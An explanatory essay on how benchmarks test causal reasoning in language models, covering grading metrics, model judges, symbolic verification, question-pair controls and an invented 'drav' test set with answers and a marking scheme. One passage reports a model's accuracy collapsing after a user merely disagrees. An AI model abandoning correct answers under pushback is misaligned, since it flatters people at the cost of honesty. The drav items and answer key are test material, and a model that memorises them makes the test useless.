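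More serious errors remain, such as the 42 answers that left out variables the analysis needed to adjust for. But the benchmark accepts only one design per question, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several may be defensible. Because the questions come from published work, the original analysis may also have been in a model's training data.

### Comparing graphs

A strict grader compares a model's graph with the reference arrow by arrow, so it can give a nearly perfect answer a low score. In the published "Asia" graph, tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a variable called "either", which points to the X-ray result and to shortness of breath. GPT-5 nano omitted "either" and drew arrows from each disease directly to the X-ray result and shortness of breath. Four of its eight arrows match the published ones, so its F1 is 0.5, although the two graphs imply almost the same medical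 relationships.

Another common measure, structural Hamming distance, counts the arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn a model's graph into the correct one, so lower is better. It rewards leaving arrows out, because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them. In the study by Saklad and colleagues, the model with the worst F1, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best distance after adjustment for the size of the graph. Before that adjustment, Opus 4.5 had the best average distance, 47.0. A model that drew no arrows would have beaten every model tested, with an average distance of 37.4, the average number of arrows in the diagrams.

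F1 avoids this problem, since an empty graph scores zero. But neither measure works when several graphs are equally correct. If a question gives only data, like the two variables with a correlation of 0.8, a fair grader has to accept every graph that fits or ask the model to list them all.

### Rubrics and model judges

Longer answers have to be read to be graded. CausalPitfalls grades them with rubrics, which list what a good answer contains. For Simpson's paradox, an answer gets full marks if it recognizes the confounder, describes the relationship within each subgroup and says that the overall relationship is misleading. It gets partial credit if it notices the discrepancy without adjusting correctly, and nothing if it relies on the overall numbers. A model can therefore earn credit for sound reasoning that ends in a mistake, but it can also earn credit for reciting standard warnings about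 confounders, which are easy to learn from textbooks.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics. Three doctoral students in statistics checked it by grading 150 of the answers, and the average gap between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. CausalPitfalls describes this as close agreement. However, the models' scores averaged only about 0.24, so if the students' scores were similar, a judge that gave every answer zero would have had an average gap of about 0.24, roughly twice GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's grades are good enough to separate o4-mini, at 43.0% with code, from Mistral 7B, at 7.7%, but they are much less convincing evidence of a difference between models a few points apart.

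Saklad and colleagues also used a model as judge, because the model being tested may describe a variable in different words from the paper. They compared four candidate judges, whose scores correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.91, so the choice among the four matters little. This agreement is not evidence that any of them agrees with people, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

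### Checking a derivation

A causal answer written as a formula can be checked more strictly. Suppose the reference answer for the drug example is P(recovery | drug, severity) and a model writes P(recovery | do(drug), severity). The formulas look different but are equal if severity is the only common cause. Their equality follows from the causal graph by Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting such expressions. One rule allows do(drug) to be replaced with drug if drug and recovery are unconnected once severity is held fixed and the arrows out of "drug" are deleted. Without severity in the formula, the rule does not apply, because the connection through severity remains.

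*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program that applies these rules and those of ordinary probability. It starts from the model's formula, tries every permitted rewriting, does the same to each result, and accepts the answer if it reaches the reference formula within 20 steps. He and colleagues had four small models write formulas for CLadder questions and graded the formulas in three ways.

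| Model | Exact match with the reference | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Exact matching rejected more than a third of Mistral 7B's answers even though they were valid. GPT-4o also made errors as a judge. An answer that matches the reference exactly must be correct, so GPT-4o wrongly rejected at least 22% of all the answers from each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. He and colleagues suspect that including the causal graph in the prompt confused GPT-4o.

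DoVerifier accepts only formulas that the rules support, but He and colleagues warn that a valid derivation guarantees nothing in practice unless the graph is accurate. In this experiment, the models supplied the graph along with the formula, so a formula could pass because it was valid for a graph that misrepresented the story. The number of possible rewritings also grows rapidly with the number of variables. On large graphs, the program may run out of steps before it finds a derivation that exists, so a rejection does not prove that the formula is wrong.

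Even when a model gives a valid formula for the right graph, it may not have derived the formula from the graph. The formula that adjusts for a confounder is standard in textbooks on causal inference, and a model could write it whenever a question mentions a third variable. That would give the right answer in the drug example but the wrong one if the third variable were a collider.

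## Controls that a test of causal reasoning needs

Yang and colleagues propose four criteria for a causal benchmark. The benchmark should ask for open answers, ask about interventions or counterfactuals in causal language, let its designers add variables step by step, and use fictional or uninformative settings so that a model cannot recall the answer.

They consider the last criterion perhaps the most important. Their example is a question about someone who forgets an umbrella on a sunny morning and gets caught in afternoon rain. A model has read millions of stories about weather and umbrellas, so it can answer without reasoning about causes. People remember such stories too, but they could also answer a similar question about a made-up world.

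Each criterion blocks some shortcuts and leaves others open.

| Criterion | Blocks | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal language | Matching by topic, which ignores direction | Recalling that aspirin cures headaches |
| Open-ended | Eliminating options, cues in the options, a tendency to say yes | Recalling a famous causal graph, reciting textbook warnings |
| Scalable | Looking up a single causal link | Patterns that stay the same at every size |
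| Non-retrievable | Recalling facts or test items | Patterns in how a program builds the questions |

CLadder, which Yang and colleagues in 2024 called perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark available, fails only the open-ended criterion outright. Yet a random forest could answer most of its questions from superficial patterns. Even if the questions were open-ended, a model could still learn patterns in how they are generated, so besides meeting the criteria, a test needs controls that show how the model reaches its answers.

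### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

If a model reasons from the case it is given, its answer should change when the causal structure changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Balanced COPA tests the first condition by giving each pair of options a second premise that reverses the answer. *CausalFlip* extends this test to yes-or-no questions about confounders, chains and colliders.

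The two questions in each CausalFlip pair are about the same three events. One pair asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no) and whether the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). In other pairs, the same wording has the opposite answers. For example, typing practice does improve typing speed during a city's budget week, and budget week increases neither. A model therefore cannot learn that the answer to one form of question is always "no".

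One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test. A model that remembered the events and repeated the learned answer would get every test question wrong. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions of each type.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
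| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with reasoning steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with the steps gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

*CausalFlip* interprets the low scores in the first two rows as a sign that the model matched questions by meaning. But if the model had copied the answer to the matching training question, it would have scored close to 0%, and it scored 52% to 66%. Training on answers alone seems to have taught it very little.

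The higher scores in the other rows may not reflect better reasoning either. The reasoning step for a typical confounder pair states that no causal path leads from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third removes the link between them. The test question is about the same three events, so the training text may already have given the model the causal graph it needed.

A program could also answer many of these questions by association, counting how often the third event appears in text with the other two. In the umbrella example, the third event is closely related to the other two, whereas a city's budget week has nothing to do with typing. This contrast is likely throughout the benchmark, because its definitions make the third event in reversed cases causally unconnected to the others. To prevent this, designers could state the mechanism in the question, so that the same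 three events can have either causal structure. They could also put both questions of each pair in the test and give credit only when both answers are right.

The researchers also tested the effect of irrelevant text by inserting the same unrelated passage before the reasoning steps in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and 9 points for the one trained with the steps gradually removed.

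### Questions that cannot be answered without the passage

Another way to block recall is to keep real passages and discard the cases that models can solve without reading them. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with cause-effect pairs that people had marked in four public collections, including EventStoryLine. They showed each pair without its passage to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model, and kept it only if none of the three identified an inherent causal link. This filter, along with one for very short descriptions and one for unclear ones, removed over 90% of the pairs.

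After further editing, 4,145 passages remained, each with three questions: one about a cause or effect in the passage, one about the result of a new action, and one about what would have happened if something had been different. Every question has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%.

| | Cause or effect in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
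| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |

All three questions share a passage, so harder passages cannot explain why the scores fall from left to right. A benchmark with only the first kind of question would have shown Qwen3 4B about 6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but on the counterfactual questions it is 30 points behind. Some of the decline may come from the answer key, because human annotators marked the answers to the first kind of question, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the other two and people then checked and edited them.

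Asking several questions about each passage also allows stricter scoring, which counts a passage as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's separate accuracies on the three questions are consistent with it getting all three right for anywhere from 48% to 73% of the passages. Judging whether the model understood a passage requires the joint figure. Random guessing would get all three right for only one in 125 passages.

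The filter worked on pairs of events, before anyone had written the questions and options, so the options may still contain cues. Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian exam for judges showed that filtering questions against one model does not protect them from a stronger one. Researchers who use METER should therefore also give each new model the finished questions without the passages. Li and colleagues add that they cannot rule out that models have trained on the public collections.

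### Cases with a missing fact

Even if every question requires the passage, a test does not show whether a model notices when the passage is insufficient. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 cases built for this and related purposes. Each case describes a situation and makes a causal claim. Some claims rest on sound evidence, such as a randomized trial, and others contain one of ten common traps, such as confounding or looking only at survivors.

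In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good response identifies the confounding and asks for the missing fact, such as whether players of similar skill received different brands at random. It does not endorse the claim that the ball improves scores until someone supplies that fact. A response that says only "more research is needed" does not count.

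A test needs sound claims as much as unsound ones, because a model that rejected every claim would otherwise seem careful. On a set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the unsound claims but accepted only 40% of the sound ones. Its overall accuracy of 68% does not show this bias toward rejection. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, toward acceptance, when it judged COPA's options one at a time.

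Geng and colleagues also compare a model's explanation with its final verdict. On 1,000 cases with traps, five models identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still endorsed the claim. A grader who looked only for the word "confounding" would have given these answers credit.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the flaw and still endorsed the claim in 55.2% of those 1,000 cases, but in another set of 1,360 unsound claims it endorsed only 1.5%. The sets were built for different purposes, and the paper does not explain why the results differ so much. The larger set contains no sound claims, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score on it.

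Some counterfactual questions have no definite answer, so CausalT5k allows the answer "conditional" as well as "valid" and "invalid". One case asks whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The answer depends on teammates, coaching and injuries that nobody can know.

Another control is to ask a question again after the user has disagreed with the model's answer. Disagreement adds no evidence about the case, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on 304 cases fell from 96.7% to 27.3%.

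### Longer chains of deduction

A gradual decline in accuracy as problems get longer is compatible with reasoning, because a reasoner who makes occasional mistakes will make more of them on longer problems. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time, for example, will get all four steps of a problem right 92% of the time, and all ten steps of a longer one 82% of the time. Yang and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that adding a variable should make no difference to a machine that has really learned a method for working out causal relations, at least within the limits of its capacity. A sudden fall to chance level beyond a familiar length, however, would suggest that the model knew only a familiar pattern.

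Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the questions in *MDC-Bench* harder by using longer causal chains and specialist subjects. They had a DeepSeek model extract chains from the introductions of research papers in seven fields and turn them into 8,422 four-option questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every COPA question correctly, but in its reasoning mode it averaged 84.6% on MDC-Bench. It averaged 59.3% when it had to choose the two options with the strongest causal link.

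Requiring two answers also makes guessing harder. There are six ways to choose two options from four, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time if order does not matter. Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.0% on this version and 50.6% on the one-answer version, where random guessing would score 25%. The one-answer questions therefore seem to contain cues that even a very weak model can use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores depended less on the length of the causal chain than on whether it had to combine several actions. On questions that ask for the effect of a cause or the cause of an effect, it scored 82.1% when the chain had at most four events and 78.5% when it was longer. On intervention questions, it did slightly better with longer chains. It chose the best single action to prevent an outcome 91.8% of the time, but the best combination of actions only 75.8% of the time.

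The length of the causal chain may have only a small effect partly because a model often does not have to follow the chain. One question asks which option has the strongest causal relationship with using artificial intelligence to catalogue library books. The correct answer, more efficient information management, is by far the most modest option. The others are eliminating unequal access to information worldwide, transforming human learning and cognition, and eliminating traditional librarians' jobs. A model could therefore find the correct answer without knowing any of the steps in between. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wrong options may be too improbable.

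A better test of longer deductions would ask about the intermediate steps as well as the relation between the two ends. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, by Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, tests whether models can infer how causal quantities combine along a graph. Suppose each extra unit of A raises B by 2, and each extra unit of B raises C by 3. If B is the only route from A to C, each extra unit of A raises C by 6. A model that gives 2 and 3 for the separate links but 5 for the whole chain has given inconsistent answers. According to Clarke and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 was the only model in that study that did not get worse as the problems became more complex.

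### Secret generators and simple baselines

Clarke and colleagues recommend that test designers keep a question generator and everything it produces secret. Researchers who compare statistical methods for causal inference have already done this, with some success. If designers cannot make the generator realistic enough or keep it secret, Clarke and colleagues recommend training a simple model on the public questions and reporting its score next to those of the language models.

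Keeping a generator secret stops a model from learning its patterns, but the model can still use shortcuts that need no prior exposure to the benchmark, such as comparing the two numbers in a treatment-effect question. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, since outsiders discovered CLadder's collider pattern and its faulty questions by reading the public code and data. One compromise would be to keep each generator secret while it is in use, then publish it and build a new one.

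A simple baseline is most useful when researchers calculate it separately for each type of question. On CLadder, for example, only the types that the random forest answered poorly, such as deterministic counterfactuals, could provide much evidence of reasoning. A baseline tests only the features its designers thought of, but removing parts of the questions, as Clarke and colleagues did, can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

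### A worked example

A model can answer COPA's toe question because hammers are associated with injuries. To test causal reasoning instead, a designer can invent an outcome, give it two possible causes that always occur together, and state which of them produces it. For example:

> A drav is a brittle pot that hangs on a wall. Every morning its keeper tosses a coin and lights the furnace if it lands heads. A lamp next to the drav is on exactly when the furnace is lit. The furnace was lit on 50 of the past 100 days, and the drav cracked on 40 of those days and on 5 of the others. Whenever the drav cracks, the keeper replaces it that evening. The furnace shakes the wall, which can crack a drav, but the lamp's light and heat can't crack one. The keeper now removes the lamp's bulb for good and changes nothing else. On about how many of the next 100 days will the drav crack, and why?

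The furnace and the lamp were on during exactly the same days, so the record links both equally to the cracks. Only the stated mechanism distinguishes them. Removing the bulb has no effect on the shaking, so the answer is 40 + 5 = 45.

Three more versions of the story make up the rest of the set.

| Version | What changes in the story | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | About 45 |
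| Flipped twin | The lamp's heat can crack a drav, and the furnace affects it in no other way | About 10 |
| Missing fact | The last two sentences about what can crack a drav are gone | The story does not settle it |
| Extra variable | Whenever the lamp is dark, an assistant pads the wall, which halves the chance of a crack if the furnace is lit and otherwise makes no difference | About 25 |

In the flipped twin, removing the bulb makes every day like the 50 days when the lamp was dark. The drav cracked on 10% of those, so the answer is 10. In the version with an extra variable, the assistant now pads the wall every day. This reduces the 40 cracks on furnace days to 20 and leaves the 5 cracks on other days, so the total is 25.

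When the mechanism is missing, the total can't be determined, because the record includes no days when the furnace was lit and the lamp was dark. The drav could crack on any number of the 50 furnace days, from none to all, so with the 5 cracks on other days, the total could be anywhere from 5 to 55. A good answer would say that the total depends on whether the furnace cracks dravs when the lamp is off, and might suggest removing the bulb for a few days to find out.

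A model that compares days with the lamp on and off will answer 10 every time, and one that assumes removing a bulb never matters will answer 45 every time. Each gets only one of the four versions right.

A grader could use this marking scheme:

- One mark for a number within 2 of the correct one. In the version with the missing fact, the mark is for declining to predict a single number.
- One mark for the reason: the furnace still shakes the wall (original), nothing heats the drav any more (flipped twin), or the wall now has padding on furnace days (extra variable). In the version with the missing fact, the answer must say what is missing.
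- No marks for an answer that points out the missing fact and then predicts a single number anyway, or for saying that one of the three complete stories does not settle the question.
- Credit for the set only if the model earns all eight marks.

The model should see each version in a new conversation, so that it cannot compare them. A program can check the numbers, but a person or a model judge has to check the reasons, which carries the risks described in the previous section.

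### Whether controls can rescue yes-or-no questions

Most of the newer tests still use fixed answer choices. CausalFlip has yes-or-no questions, METER has five options and MDC-Bench has four. CausalT5k requires a verdict from a short list, although it also examines the model's written explanation.

The drav set would work as yes-or-no questions too. "Will removing the bulb reduce the number of cracks?" has the answer no in the original and yes in both the flipped twin and the version with an extra variable. For the version with the missing fact, the question becomes "Does the story say enough to tell?", and the answer is no. If a model guesses each answer independently, it gets all four right with probability

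1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 = 6.25%

Giving credit only when every answer in a set is correct lowers the chance level from 50% to about 6%. It also widens the gap between good and mediocre models, as the table shows for models whose errors are independent.

| Model | Score per question | Score per set of four |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 6% |
| Always says yes | 50% | 0% |
| Answers each question correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 41% |
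| Answers each question correctly 95% of the time | 95% | 81% |

The 1/16 chance of completing a set applies only to a model that guesses every answer. A model whose shortcut solves three of the four versions would complete half of the sets by guessing on the remaining one. Scoring by sets also makes results less precise. A test of 500 questions contains only 125 sets, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction.

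A yes-or-no test with these controls can be better evidence than an open question without them. A model may reproduce the famous "Cancer" graph from its name by memory alone, but to complete most of the sets in a new collection of such stories, it must respond to the stated mechanisms or to some subtler pattern. Success on the new sets supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the model can follow a mechanism described to it.

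The yes-or-no format still loses information that the open version provides. A model that compares days with the lamp on and off will say yes to both the flipped twin and the version with an extra variable, and both answers are right. Its failure to account for the shaking shows only when it has to give a number and answers 10 instead of 25. Asking whether the story says enough also hints that something may be missing, while the open version gives no such hint. It would be sensible to screen many models with yes-or-no sets, which takes little effort, and then ask the open questions of those that do well.

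### The costs

Invented settings can be so unnatural that a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it can't reason causally. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of Corr2Cause, a benchmark that describes variables only by letters and lists which of them are independent. They suspect that people who don't know the relevant algorithm would also fail. Benchmark designers therefore need to test people on the same questions, as Li and colleagues did for METER.

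Invented settings also leave out an important part of causal reasoning, which is using causal knowledge to decide what to look for, such as severity in the drug example. The drav story names every variable that matters, so it cannot test this skill. Questions about real studies can test it, but the studies may be in the models' training data.

Models may also ignore the invented setting. CLadder's questions begin with an instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model may not follow it. Real lamps get hot, so a model might answer that the lamp cracks the drav even though the story rules this out. The flipped twin would expose this error, because such a model would give the same answer to both versions.

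A wrong answer would not show whether the model misunderstood the rule or understood it but answered from habit. Asking the model to restate the rule before it answers would help separate these two cases, but the request is also a hint, so researchers could report scores with and without it.

Writing good questions and grading the answers carefully take a lot of work. CausalT5k began with 120 contributors, and about a third of its 7,609 candidate cases did not make it into the final benchmark. With 500 sets like the drav example, each model would produce 2,000 answers, and reading them at two minutes each would take 67 hours. Graders could save time by checking the numbers first and reading only the sets in which all of them are right, but they would miss sound reasoning that ended in a slip.

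Designers often have language models write the questions to save effort, which creates further problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote METER's questions and wrong options, and newer Gemini models were among those tested, so they may have been familiar with its style. For CausalT5k, cases written by language models reached human reviewers only if two models agreed on the answer, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

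Designers could easily generate thousands of drav stories by changing the names and numbers, but every copy of the original version would have the same solution, which is to add the two counts of cracks. A model trained on enough copies could learn to do this without considering what the lamp does. Designers would need to write new stories with different structures, keep them secret until after the test, and check how well a random forest trained on the old stories does on the new ones.
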